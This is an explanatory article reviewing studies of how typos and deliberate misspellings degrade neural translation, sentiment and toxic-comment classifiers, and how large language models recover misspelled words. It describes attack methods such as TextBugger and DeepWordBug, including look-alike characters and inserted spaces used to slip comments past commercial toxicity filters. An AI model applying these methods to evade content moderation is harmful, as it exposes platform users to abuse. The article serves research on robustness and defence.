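# Character-level noise attacks on neural translation, sentiment analysis and toxic comment detection

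## The tasks, the models and the four studies

Character noise is any change to the individual letters of a text, such as swapping two neighbours, dropping a letter or typing a wrong one. It may come from a hurried typist, a random number generator, or somebody who wants a program to misread the text. Between 2017 and 2019, four groups of researchers measured how much it harms the neural networks that translate text or sort it into categories. The earliest study, *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, 2017), starts from a sentence about a restaurant bill. Its noisy version opens "I used my card ot purchase a meal no the mneu", which an experienced reader follows with little effort. In February 2017 Google Translate turned the clean sentence into fluent German, but from the noisy one it produced "Ich benutzte meine Karte ot Kauf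 eine Mahlzeit nicht die Mneu". Two of the misspelled words came through untranslated, and "no" (a typo for "on") became "nicht", the German for "not". The noise also affected the translation of a correctly spelled word, turning the verb "purchase" into the noun "Kauf".

Heigold and colleagues hold that a translation system should preserve what the writer meant, even when the letters are corrupted. They consider but reject the view that a faithful translation of corrupted English is corrupted German. By their standard, the test measures the gap between what a reader and a model recover from a damaged text, so it is fair only where a reader can recover the meaning. Later in the same example sentence, the noise changes the amount 10.74 to 1.074, and Heigold and colleagues grant that a reader would probably not correct that.

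### Three tasks and their measures

Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a neural network that has learned from pairs of sentences, each pair an original and its human translation. Researchers usually score it with BLEU, a number from 0 to 100 for how far the word sequences of the machine's output overlap with those of a reference translation. In its common form it is

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

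where $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $B$ is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. Good translations rarely come near 100, because there are many correct ways to word a sentence. The systems in Belinkov and Bisk's *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) scored between about 26 and 43 on clean text, depending on the system and the language, and those of Heigold and colleagues about 31. Absolute scores from different test sets do not compare well. The informative figure is the drop on the same sentences once somebody has added noise to them. BLEU is also blind to importance, so a wrong sum of money can cost no more than a wrong article.

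Sentiment analysis assigns a text to a category such as positive or negative. For this task, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, averaging about 216 words, and 10,662 short review excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes, averaging 32. Toxic comment detection is also a classification task, but the classifier must separate insults, threats, obscenity and the like from ordinary comments. For this, Li and colleagues used 12,630 toxic and 12,630 harmless Wikipedia comments, labelled by human raters. Because the two classes are equal in size, guessing gives 50% accuracy. On a real forum, where most comments are presumably harmless, a filter that let everything through would have high accuracy but be useless, so results from balanced data do not carry over directly to real moderation.

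Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label the attack changes from correct to wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. An attacker targets only those 90, since the other ten are already mislabelled, and flips 45 of them. The success rate is 50% and the accuracy under attack is 45%. In general, if accuracy on clean text is $A$ and the success rate on correctly labelled texts is $s$, accuracy under attack is $A(1-s)$.

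Heigold and colleagues added one task, morphological tagging, in which the model marks each word with its part of speech and grammatical features such as number or case. The score is the share of correct tags. Tagging is simpler than translation because every word gets exactly one tag and the order never changes.

### Two kinds of network and three units of input

A neural network computes with numbers, so the first step is to cut the text into units and replace each unit with a list of numbers, called its vector. The network learns these vectors during training, along with its other parameters.

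A recurrent network takes the units one after another and keeps a running state, which it updates at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the current unit and $h_t$ is the state after it. The final state depends on the whole review, and a classifier can predict the label from it. These studies usually use the LSTM (long short-term memory), a variant with additional parts that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. For translation, one recurrent network encodes the source sentence and a second one generates the target sentence word by word.

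A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors, called filters, along the text, and each filter responds strongly wherever its pattern occurs. Belinkov and Bisk used a character CNN, a convolutional network that builds a vector for each word from its letters. Their model has 1,000 filters, each six characters wide. It keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the word, and these 1,000 numbers form the word's vector. A recurrent network then processes the vectors. The two designs are often combined in this way.

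The choice of unit affects how a model handles rare words. A word-based model has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every word outside it with the same symbol, the unknown token. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) avoids this by building units from smaller pieces. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until it has a set number of units. Frequent words end up whole, while rare ones are left in fragments. Heigold and colleagues give the example of "used", which is a single unit, and "purchase", which splits into "purcha" and "se". The more units BPE is allowed, the closer they are to whole words rather than single characters. For translation, Heigold and colleagues allowed 50,000.

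Finally, a model can take individual characters as input. Similar spellings then have similar representations, but the sequences become several times longer, which takes more computation and makes it harder to connect distant parts of a sentence. Researchers had moved towards characters and fragments mainly to handle rare words and languages with many word endings. They could also hope for tolerance to typos, since a model that receives letters can at least in principle detect that "mneu" resembles "menu". Three of the four studies test this by including character-based models. The exception is the study by Li and colleagues, who trained word-based classifiers for their white-box attacks and did not know how the outside services were built.

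### Average errors and worst cases

Robustness can mean how well a model handles typical typos or how well it withstands misspellings chosen to defeat it. Someone who types quickly into a translator cares about the first. Someone who runs a comment filter also has to worry about a user who tries one misspelling after another until a comment gets through.

Random noise answers the first. Let $x$ be a text, $y$ the right answer, $f$ the model and $L$ a measure of its error. A test with random noise estimates the average

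$$\mathbb{E}_{n \sim N}\big[L(f(n(x)),\, y)\big]$$

over alterations $n$ from some distribution $N$. A targeted attack looks for the few edits that do the most harm,

$$\max_{x' :\, d(x, x') \le k} L(f(x'),\, y)$$

among all texts $x'$ that lie within a distance $k$ of the original.

Random and targeted edits can produce very different error rates. Li and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words in IMDB reviews and changed an LSTM classifier's output in 0.8% of cases. When they chose the words and edits for their effect on the same classifier, they changed its output in 86.7% of cases while altering only 6.9% of the words. A tester who had tried only random edits would have called this classifier very robust. Conversely, a high attack success rate does not show how often ordinary typing errors cause wrong outputs, because typists do not choose their errors to mislead the model. A failed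 attack does not prove a model safe either, because there are too many possible edits to try them all, and any practical search may miss the most damaging one.

Heigold and colleagues estimate that if words have six letters on average, replacing 10% of all characters at random puts about one typo in every second word, a lot more than most people leave in an email. Belinkov and Bisk went further in one of their tests and swapped two letters in every word of four letters or more. Tests with this much noise show where a system breaks, but they are less informative about how well it works for the average user.

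The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction. Belinkov and Bisk call their altered sentences "adversarial examples" and speak of "black-box adversarial training", but they applied rules and lists of human spelling errors without choosing any alteration for its effect on a model. Their results are therefore measurements of the first kind.

A real attack depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how much a small change in each word's vector would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs. This is normal with an online service, where each query may also cost money or count against a limit. Services differ in how much information they return. The sentiment service ParallelDots, for example, returned confidence values for the labels positive,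 neutral and negative, which added up to 1. Li and colleagues describe the black-box attacker as someone who sees either the label or the confidence values, but their procedure ranks words by changes in confidence. A service that returned only the label would therefore have been harder to attack than the ones they report on.

The distance $d$ in the formula is usually the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. "Awful" and "awfull" are at distance 1. "Menu" and "mneu" are at distance 2, because a swap is not a basic operation and takes two edits. A limit on the edit distance keeps an altered text looking like the original. This is meant to ensure that people still understand it, but it does so only roughly, because a small edit can change the meaning. Changing 10.74 to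 1.074 also takes two edits, like the harmless "mneu", and "now" is one substitution away from "not".

### The four studies in order

Heigold and colleagues released their preprint in April 2017. They tested how randomly swapping, scrambling and replacing letters affected morphological tagging in English and German and translation from German into English, and compared characters with BPE fragments as input. The conference version (Heigold, Varanasi and colleagues, 2018) added Stalin Varanasi as an author and appeared under the same title at the March 2018 meeting of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas in Boston.

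Belinkov and Bisk presented their paper as a talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018. They tested three systems that translated French, German and Czech texts into English. One system was based on BPE fragments, and the other two read characters. They used both synthetic noise, which a rule generates, and natural noise, which consists of spelling errors people made in Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays.

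Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) studied deliberate attacks rather than accidental errors in *Black-Box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. Their method, DeepWordBug, uses a classifier's outputs to find the words that matter most to the classifier's decision, then misspells them. They tested it on a recurrent classifier that reads words and a convolutional one that reads characters, using eight collections of news items, reviews, questions, encyclopedia entries and emails. The paper was published at a workshop of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

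Li and colleagues presented TextBugger at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2019. They attacked their own classifiers with white-box access and outside systems with black-box access. The outside systems, ten for sentiment and five for toxicity, included services from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared TextBugger with DeepWordBug. One of TextBugger's five edits replaces a whole word with a related one, so its success rates do not measure character noise alone.

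All of these models belong to an earlier generation. Transformers, a different network design, have since replaced recurrent and convolutional networks in most translation and classification work, and large language models built on transformers now do both jobs. The commercial services have changed as well. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. Perspective, the Google service that scores comments for toxicity, will close after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and its operators offer no help with moving to a replacement.

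## The character edits and what a model receives after them

The four studies together use ten kinds of character edit. The table applies nine of them to the word "noise". The tenth requires a real misspelling made by a person, so its example is the German "selbst" ("self"). The edit distances are for these examples, and scrambling a longer word usually gives a larger distance.

| Edit | Example | Edit distance | Used by |
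|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of two neighbours | noise → nosie | 2 | all four studies |
| Scramble with the ends fixed | noise → nisoe | 2 | Heigold and colleagues; Belinkov and Bisk |
| Full scramble | noise → iones | 4 | Belinkov and Bisk |
| Flip (random replacement) | noise → noqse | 1 | Heigold and colleagues; Gao and colleagues |
| Replacement by a keyboard neighbour | noise → noide | 1 | Belinkov and Bisk; Li and colleagues |
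| Deletion | noise → nose | 1 | Gao and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Inserted letter | noise → noirse | 1 | Gao and colleagues |
| Inserted space | noise → no ise | 1 | Li and colleagues |
| Look-alike character | noise → n0ise | 1 | Li and colleagues |
| Recorded human error | selbst → sebst | 1 | Belinkov and Bisk |

Edits with the same name can differ between papers. When Belinkov and Bisk swap letters, they leave a word's first and last letters in place, as do Li and colleagues. Heigold and colleagues do not, which is how "to" became "ot" in the restaurant sentence. They also go through each word from left to right and decide at every position whether to swap, so a letter can move more than one place. One swap at the start of "menu" gives "emnu", and another at the next position gives "enmu", which leaves the m two places from where it started. Heigold and colleagues' flips can substitute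 almost any character, as when "line" becomes "lin4", whereas Gao and colleagues substitute only letters.

A scramble reorders a word's letters without losing any, while a flip replaces one letter and leaves the rest in place. The number of possible scrambles depends on the word's length. Because the first and last letters stay fixed, a word of $n$ different letters has $(n-2)!$ possible orders, including the correct spelling. "Purchase" has 720. "Card" has two, so a random scramble leaves it intact half the time, and a three-letter word never changes. This is why "card" and "the" are unchanged in the scrambled version of the restaurant sentence, even though the procedure applies to every word.

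Some of the edits that Li and colleagues use imitate typing errors, but others are disguises, such as "fo0lish", which few people would type by accident. Inserting a space exploits the way software for English uses spaces to separate words. Li and colleagues say that they only insert a space in words shorter than six characters, because a longer word might split into two real ones, but the examples they print ("f oolish", "awfull y", "clich es") all come from seven-letter words.

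For natural noise, Belinkov and Bisk built a lookup table of recorded misspellings for each correct word and drew one at random when a word had several. They also inspected about 40 of the German errors by hand. Roughly a third (34%) followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another 32% left out a letter, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". The remainder included swapped letters ("Eltren" for "Eltern"). With so few examples these percentages are rough, but they suggest that the study's own swaps, scrambles and keyboard slips do not imitate the most common human errors. The French errors resemble typing slips even less, because most are wrong accents, confusions between words that sound alike, and wrong grammatical endings. Many of these errors are correctly spelled words in the wrong place.

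### How much of a text each study alters

Heigold and colleagues set a rate for each character position, 10% for tagging and 5% for translation. If every letter flips independently with probability $p$, the chance that a word of $n$ letters changes at all is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a 5% rate, a six-letter word has a $1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.265$ chance of being changed. At 10%, the chance is 47%. Longer words are more likely to change, so at 5% a two-letter word changes about 10% of the time and a twelve-letter word 46% of the time. The noise therefore mostly changes long words, which tend to carry more of a sentence's content than "to" or "of". Scrambling has no such rate and applies to the whole text, so a lower score under scrambling than under swaps at 5% reflects the greater amount of noise as well as the kind.

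Belinkov and Bisk alter nearly every word they can. They make one swap in each longer word, one keyboard slip in every word, or a full scramble of every word. For natural noise, they replace each word that has an entry in the lookup table. The French table has 65,156 words and covers 41% of the test text, while the German table has only 1,344 words but covers 40%. The Czech table covers 51%. The German table presumably contains mostly common, short words, since its coverage falls to 25% among words of more than four characters. The errors are natural, but they occur more often than they would in ordinary writing. Someone who once typed "nichst" for "nichts" usually gets the word right, but in the test text every "nichts" is wrong.

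The attack by Gao and colleagues keeps misspelling words until the edit distance reaches a fixed limit, even if the label has already changed. Their main results use a limit of 30, which means 30 misspelled words when each edit adds 1 to the distance. The emails in their spam collection average 190 words, so the attack alters about 16% of the words. The items in their AG's News collection average only 41 words, so the attack may misspell about three quarters of an item, and it is debatable whether this still counts as a small change. Gao and colleagues also plot results for smaller limits and report that many attacks succeed with an edit distance of 5. They found swaps less effective than the other edits because each swap adds 2 to the distance.

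Li and colleagues stop editing a text as soon as the label changes. They also give up if the altered text differs too much from the original. To check this, they turn both texts into vectors with a separate language model and require the cosine of the angle between the vectors to stay above 0.8. Against the ten outside sentiment systems, their attack altered an average of 1.2% to 8.9% of the words in an IMDB review, or roughly 3 to 19 words out of 216.

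### One misspelled word in three kinds of model

When Heigold and colleagues scramble the restaurant sentence, "purchase" becomes "pchasure". What a model receives depends on its input units.

A word-based model receives the unknown token in place of "pchasure", so it gets no information specific to that word. The same happens to "used", "meal", "menu", "total", "receipt", "when", "check", "transaction" and "show", so the model receives ten copies of one symbol among words like "my", "on" and "the". A sentence about a restaurant bill and a sentence about a burglary could then look the same. The unknown token also has its own learned vector, so it isn't a neutral input.

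For a word-based model, the choice of edit therefore hardly matters. "Pchasure", "purchse" and "purchaze" all become the same unknown token, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that their four edits work about equally well, although swaps require a larger edit distance. An inserted space does slightly more, because it turns one word into two, each of which may be unknown. Changing only the case of a letter can also affect the prediction, as changing "no" to "No" did in one review that Li and colleagues attacked. They guess that the model had separate vectors for the two forms.

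Gao and colleagues argue that misspelling a word almost always produces a string outside the vocabulary. There are $26^7$, or about 8 billion, strings of seven letters, and a typical vocabulary has at most 50,000 words. Even if all of those words had seven letters, the chance that a random seven-letter string is in the vocabulary would be about 1 in 160,000.

This count overstates the case because a misspelling is one or two edits from a real word, not a random string, and many real words have similar spellings. "Noise" without its i is "nose", and "on" with its letters swapped is "no". Such collisions should be most common among short words, since there are only 17,576 three-letter strings and many of them are words. A collision gives the model a wrong word instead of an unknown one, and either can cause an error. A vocabulary built from raw web text may also include common misspellings.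 The conclusion still seems right for longer words, though. Gao and colleagues varied their classifier's vocabulary between 5,000 and 20,000 words, and the attack worked about as well each time.

Byte-pair encoding never needs the unknown token for ordinary letters, because it can always fall back on single characters. But it only produces large, informative units when the letters appear in the expected order. "Purchase" splits into "purcha" and "se", while the scrambled "pchasure" splits into "p", "cha" and "sure", so the two versions have no unit in common. "Sure" is also a word in its own right, with a vector that the model learned from sentences about certainty, so this fragment suggests the wrong meaning. When scrambled, "used" goes from a single unit to "u", "es" and "d", and "transaction" goes from two units to six.

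The subwords still preserve the spelling, so a BPE model could in principle learn that "p", "cha", "sure" stands for "purchase". But training on clean text does not teach the model this, and it would have to learn a vast number of misspellings separately.

Characters come closest to preserving the word. "Pchasure" and "purchase" consist of the same eight letters, and a single typo changes only one or two of the inputs. The trouble begins when the network looks for patterns of letters. An eight-letter word gives the six-character filters of Belinkov and Bisk three windows: "purcha", "urchas" and "rchase". A swap of the c and the h in the middle changes all three. Each filter still receives four correct letters out of six, so its response may weaken rather than vanish. A wrong first letter, by contrast, touches only one window. Belinkov and Bisk expected keyboard slips to do less damage than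 scrambles because most of the word stays intact, but they note that the new character will often break a pattern that the model relies on. (How filters adapt when the training text contains noise is a separate matter.)

Character-level input also does not by itself protect a model from look-alikes. A reader hardly notices "0" in place of "o", but a character model receives them as two different symbols, with no information about their shapes. Unless the training text contained such spellings, a zero is as foreign in that position as a "q" would be.

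### Inside large language models

Most large language models still split text into fragments with BPE or a similar method, so typos break up their input in much the same way. Yet they answer many misspelled questions correctly, and research from 2025 and 2026 has examined their internal workings to find out how. A transformer keeps one vector, the hidden state, for each input unit, or token, and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information between positions, and then a feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately.

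A typo changes both the letters and the boundaries between tokens. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the boundaries by taking correctly spelled problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and making every character a separate token. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% correct, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. Smaller models lost more. The 8-billion version of Llama 3.1 fell from 82.8% to 69.6%, and the smallest Qwen3 from 58.9% to 24.0%. The written answers did not mention the strange input or put the problem back together, so any repair happened inside the network.

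Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tried to observe that repair. They gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single characters. At each layer and position, they compared the hidden state with the input vectors of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary and noted the five best matches. If $T$ is the set of tokens that the normally processed text would contain, and $P^{(\ell)}$ is the set of all tokens among the best matches at layer $\ell$, the recovery score is

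$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|T \cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|}$$

A score of 1 would mean that every original token shows up somewhere in that layer, even though the model received only letters. The table gives the highest score in any layer and the change in accuracy, each as a range over four sets of questions.

| Model | Highest recovery score | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7% to 96.8% | −3.5 to −7.8 |
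| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1% to 55.4% | −2.3 to −9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9% to 71.2% | −30.8 to −35.8 |

All three models evidently rebuild many of the words. A token counts as recovered no matter where it appears in the text, which could inflate the score. But Yang and colleagues repeated the test with each token restricted to its own letters and reached the same conclusions.

Whether recovery explains accuracy is less clear. Llama recovers more words than Qwen but loses far more of its accuracy. Timing may partly explain this, because Llama recovers about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the others only much later, possibly after the layers that would have used them. Yang and colleagues report that early recovery correlates with robustness within a model family, but they found no single architectural feature that explains the differences between families. Another possibility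 is that Qwen stores words in a form that this decoding method misses.

They then tested whether the models use the recovered words. For a token $t$ with output vector $w_t$, they altered the hidden states $h$ at the positions of its letters:

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t\rangle\, w_t$$

If $w_t$ has length 1, this removes the part of the hidden state that points in the direction of $t$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Doing this from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy sharply, but starting later made little difference. Even in Llama, which recovers a quarter of the words early, removing those words lowered accuracy a lot. This is fairly good evidence that the models work with rebuilt words rather than reasoning over letters. The rebuilding seems to depend on attention between the letters of the same word, because blocking this attention in the first five layers reduced recovery,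 and blocking it from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy.

But none of these questions contained a misspelling, so a model that can join p, u, r, c, h, a, s and e into "purchase" may still fail on "pchasure".

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could name a word from a definition containing typos, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly without typos, then inserted random letters or digits into the words that mattered most for the answer, producing texts like "a youneg s5wan". With one typo, the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters still answered 86%, 93% and 95% correctly. Larger models also did better than smaller ones when there were more typos, up to 16. Random typing errors would probably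 do less harm, because these typos were placed in the most important words.

The study's best idea is its control. "Young" is normally one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", so any difference inside the model could come from the extra token rather than the wrong letter. Tsuji and colleagues therefore also fed in the correct word split into the same number of pieces, "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron $n$ in the feed-forward networks by

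$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

where $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation on each version of the text. They called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons. In Gemma 2 many of these are in the early layers, and in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 many are in the late ones. All three families also have many in the middle layers, where models combine information from the wider context. From this, Tsuji and colleagues conclude that models repair typos partly from the neighbouring fragments and partly from the meaning of the sentence.

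The evidence that these neurons repair misspellings is weak, though the conclusion is plausible. If they did, switching them off should mainly hurt misspelled text. Compared with switching off random neurons, switching these off lowered the smallest Gemma model's score by 14 percentage points on both misspelled and clean text. The drop was 6 points on both for the 9-billion-parameter model, and 3 points on misspelled text and 2 on clean text for the largest. These figures give little sign that the neurons have a special role in handling typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons seem to have a wider role in processing grammar or word forms.

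Models acquire their tolerance during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining using its published intermediate versions. They split programming tasks into unusual tokens or added typos, and measured how far the last token's hidden state moved from its position for the normal text. Although the model had trained only on the standard split, the displacement from unusual splits shrank considerably as training went on, but never to zero. The average displacement from typos levelled off in every layer they plotted except the last, where displacement grew for both kinds of change. The last layer only rescales the output of the one before, so this growth may not mean that the model does anything new there.

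Small and older models tolerate character edits much less well. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared what GPT-2 writes after a clean passage and after an altered one, scoring the difference from 0 for identical text to 1 for entirely different text. Replacing 5% of the characters with keyboard neighbours gave a score of 0.51, while replacing 5% of the tokens with random ones gave 0.18. The two rates are not equivalent, because at 5% per character a typo hits a four-letter token about 19% of the time, and it usually breaks the token into several pieces as well.

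Chan and colleagues also found that typos changed the hidden states more than most other alterations did, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. Their method compares hidden states at the same position in each text, and when a typo adds a token, the positions after it no longer correspond. The split control of Tsuji and colleagues avoids part of this problem, as does looking only at the last token.

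In another experiment, Zhuo and colleagues inserted a noise character after every character of the mathematics problems. With the letter A as noise, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B dropped to 3.2%, well below its accuracy with two As after every character. A single A often merged with the letters next to it into one token, and the anomaly disappeared when they forced every character to be its own token. The model performed better with isolated letters than with tokens that combined text and noise, so small fragments may not be the worst outcome for a large model. Similarly, "sure" is a more misleading piece of "pchasure" than the separate letters would be.

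When the noise consisted of invisible control characters, Qwen often wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. Without its extended reasoning mode, it attempted this in 67% of its answers, compared with only 5% for Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen's final answer was right 93% of the time when the rewritten problem was accurate, 28% when it contained mistakes, and 33% when there was no rewritten problem. Easier problems may be easier both to rewrite and to solve, but the rewriting does seem to help. An instruction to remove the noise raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. Qwen wrote the clean problem in whole words and fragments instead of copying it letter by letter, so it had probably recognised the words before it began to write. Noise after every character is unlike ordinary typing, though, and a model may not rewrite a question with two typos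 in it.

### Korean typing errors inside a syllable

Nearly all of this work assumes that a typing error changes one visible character. In Korean, writers type individual letters, called jamo, and the computer assembles them into syllable blocks. The block 감 ("gam") consists of ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ. A slip can therefore happen inside what software treats as a single character. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) distinguishes two results. If the writer misses the final consonant, 감 becomes 가 ("ga"), a well-formed syllable that is wrong in its context. If the writer swaps two letters, the block becomes ㄱㅁㅏ, which is not a syllable. Each typo is one slip at the keyboard, but measured in visible characters, the first has an edit distance of 1 and the second a distance of 3. An edit-distance limit designed for English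 would treat these similar typos very differently.

Lee and Lee tested four models with between 2.4 and about 8 billion parameters on KMMLU, a collection of 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean examinations. They altered 5% to 25% of the syllables in each question and left the answer choices clean. The errors included missing final consonants, swapped letters, letters replaced with those on neighbouring keys, repeated letters and missing spaces. Accuracy fell steadily as the errors increased. The largest drop was 10.0 percentage points, for the 7.8-billion-parameter version of EXAONE, a Korean-English model. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B lost up to 7.0 points. Missing spaces did almost no harm, even at the highest rate. Lee and Lee suggest that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, finds many of the word boundaries anyway.

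They also conclude that larger models are no better protected, since the larger EXAONE lost more than the 2.4-billion-parameter version when letters were swapped. This seems to contradict the English results, but those cover more models and a wider range of sizes, while the Korean comparison covers only two models in one family. A larger model that starts from a higher score can also lose more percentage points before it falls to the 25% that guessing earns. The Korean finding is therefore a reason to test larger Korean models rather than a general rule.

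A model's hidden states indicate that a question is misspelled, even in cases where the model fails to work out what the writer meant. Lee and Lee used a linear classifier to tell clean questions from misspelled ones by the hidden state of the last token. They trained it on three types of error and tested it on a fourth, with questions from a different collection. Given one misspelled and one clean question, the classifier picked out the misspelled one 90.5% to 94.3% of the time on average, depending on the model. Swapped letters, which expose loose jamo, were the easiest to detect, and missing final consonants were the hardest for all four models. The pattern the classifier detected differed from the one that appears when a model gets a clean question wrong.

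## Translation of scrambled and misspelled text

Heigold and colleagues trained two German-to-English translation systems and tested both on newstest2016, a standard set of news articles. The systems differ only in how they split the German input. One splits each word into BPE fragments and the other splits it into characters, and in both an LSTM combines the pieces into one vector per word. Both output English in BPE fragments, so a difference in how well they handle typos should come from the input units.

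The table gives BLEU scores for the versions trained only on clean text. In the mixed test, half the sentences are clean, a fifth contain swaps, a fifth contain flips and a tenth are scrambled.

| Test text | BPE model | Character model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| Swaps at 5% | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| Flips at 5% | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| Every word scrambled | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Mixed | 21.9 | 21.1 |

With 5% swaps, the BPE model keeps 63% of its clean score and the character model keeps 81%. Flips at the same rate lower the scores more, because a flip destroys a letter while a swap only moves it. Flips also affect slightly more words, since a six-letter word has six letters to flip but only five neighbouring pairs to swap. Scrambling leaves almost nothing of either model's translation intact.

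Heigold and colleagues write that the character model does better or no worse than the BPE model in all noise conditions. The mixed test seems to contradict this, because there the BPE model is ahead by 0.8 points. But the character model's 21.1 does not fit the rest of its column. Weighting its other scores by their share of the mixed test gives

$$0.5 \cdot 30.7 + 0.2 \cdot 25.0 + 0.2 \cdot 21.7 + 0.1 \cdot 5.4 \approx 25.2$$

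BLEU for a whole test set is not exactly the average of its parts, so a small gap would mean little. But the same calculation predicts the mixed scores of the two noise-trained versions to within 0.1 points. For the clean-trained BPE model it predicts 23.3, which is 1.4 too high, and for the clean-trained character model it is off by 4.1. The 21.1 may therefore be an error, in which case the claim holds. Or Heigold and colleagues may have meant only the noise-trained versions, where the character model scores higher on every noisy test.

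Noise harms morphological tagging less than translation. On English text, 10% swaps, 10% flips and scrambling each lowered a character-based tagger's accuracy from about 95% to about 80%, roughly quadrupling the number of wrong tags. A tagger can probably label a garbled word after "the" as a noun from context, but translating the word requires identifying it. A convolutional tagger did about as well as a recurrent one. MarMoT, an older statistical tagger without a neural network, scored 5 to 10 points lower than both in all the noisy tests, so sensitivity to typos is not limited to neural networks.

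### Three systems and the errors people make

The three systems that Belinkov and Bisk compared differ in their input, their output and how they were trained. The first, char2char, reads a sentence as a string of characters and writes the translation character by character. The second, Nematus, works with BPE fragments and had done very well in translation competitions. Belinkov and Bisk used existing German and Czech models for both. They trained the third system, charCNN, themselves on between 122,000 and 235,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. It builds word vectors from letters with the filters described earlier but writes whole English words.

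The test texts were also TED talks, which gave charCNN an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of text. This makes the study a less clean comparison of input units than the one by Heigold and colleagues.

The ideal test of natural noise would use misspelled texts with professional translations. Belinkov and Bisk had none, so they inserted recorded errors into the TED talks. The French errors come from Wikipedia's edit history, and the German ones from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' writing. The Czech errors come from essays by non-native speakers, which linguists had annotated by hand. These errors include wrong capital letters, confusions between consonants such as z and s, wrong inflections and colloquial forms. Belinkov and Bisk kept only corrections that replaced one word with one other word, which left an average of about 2.5 misspellings for each word in their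 tables of errors.

Most of these errors are small changes in spelling, even when they stem from pronunciation or grammar. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, found that flips, insertions, deletions and swaps could produce 64% of the Czech errors, 70% of the French and 80% of the German. Single swaps were the rarest of the four operations in all three languages, although all the early studies include them.

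These are the BLEU scores of the clean-trained systems:

| System | Clean | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard slip | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
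| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

Every system loses more than half its score under every kind of noise. Natural errors appear mildest, but the table does not establish this because they altered only 40% to 51% of the words, while the synthetic edits altered almost every word they could. Belinkov and Bisk also plot German scores against the percentage of altered words, which is a fairer comparison, and find substantial drops even with small amounts of noise.

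The number of damaged words seems to matter more than how badly each one is damaged. When Belinkov and Bisk scrambled the inner letters of words instead of swapping just two of them, the French score went only from 10.52 to 9.71, and the Czech charCNN score even rose slightly, from 6.56 to 6.67. (A scramble often leaves a four-letter word unchanged, which a swap does not.)

Nematus did worst of the three German systems under swaps, keyboard slips and natural errors, which is consistent with the weakness of BPE in the other study. In Czech, however, it scored highest of the three under natural errors, and all three systems lost about the same proportion of their clean scores. Character-based systems therefore have a clear advantage on synthetic noise, but it is doubtful that they have one on the errors people make.

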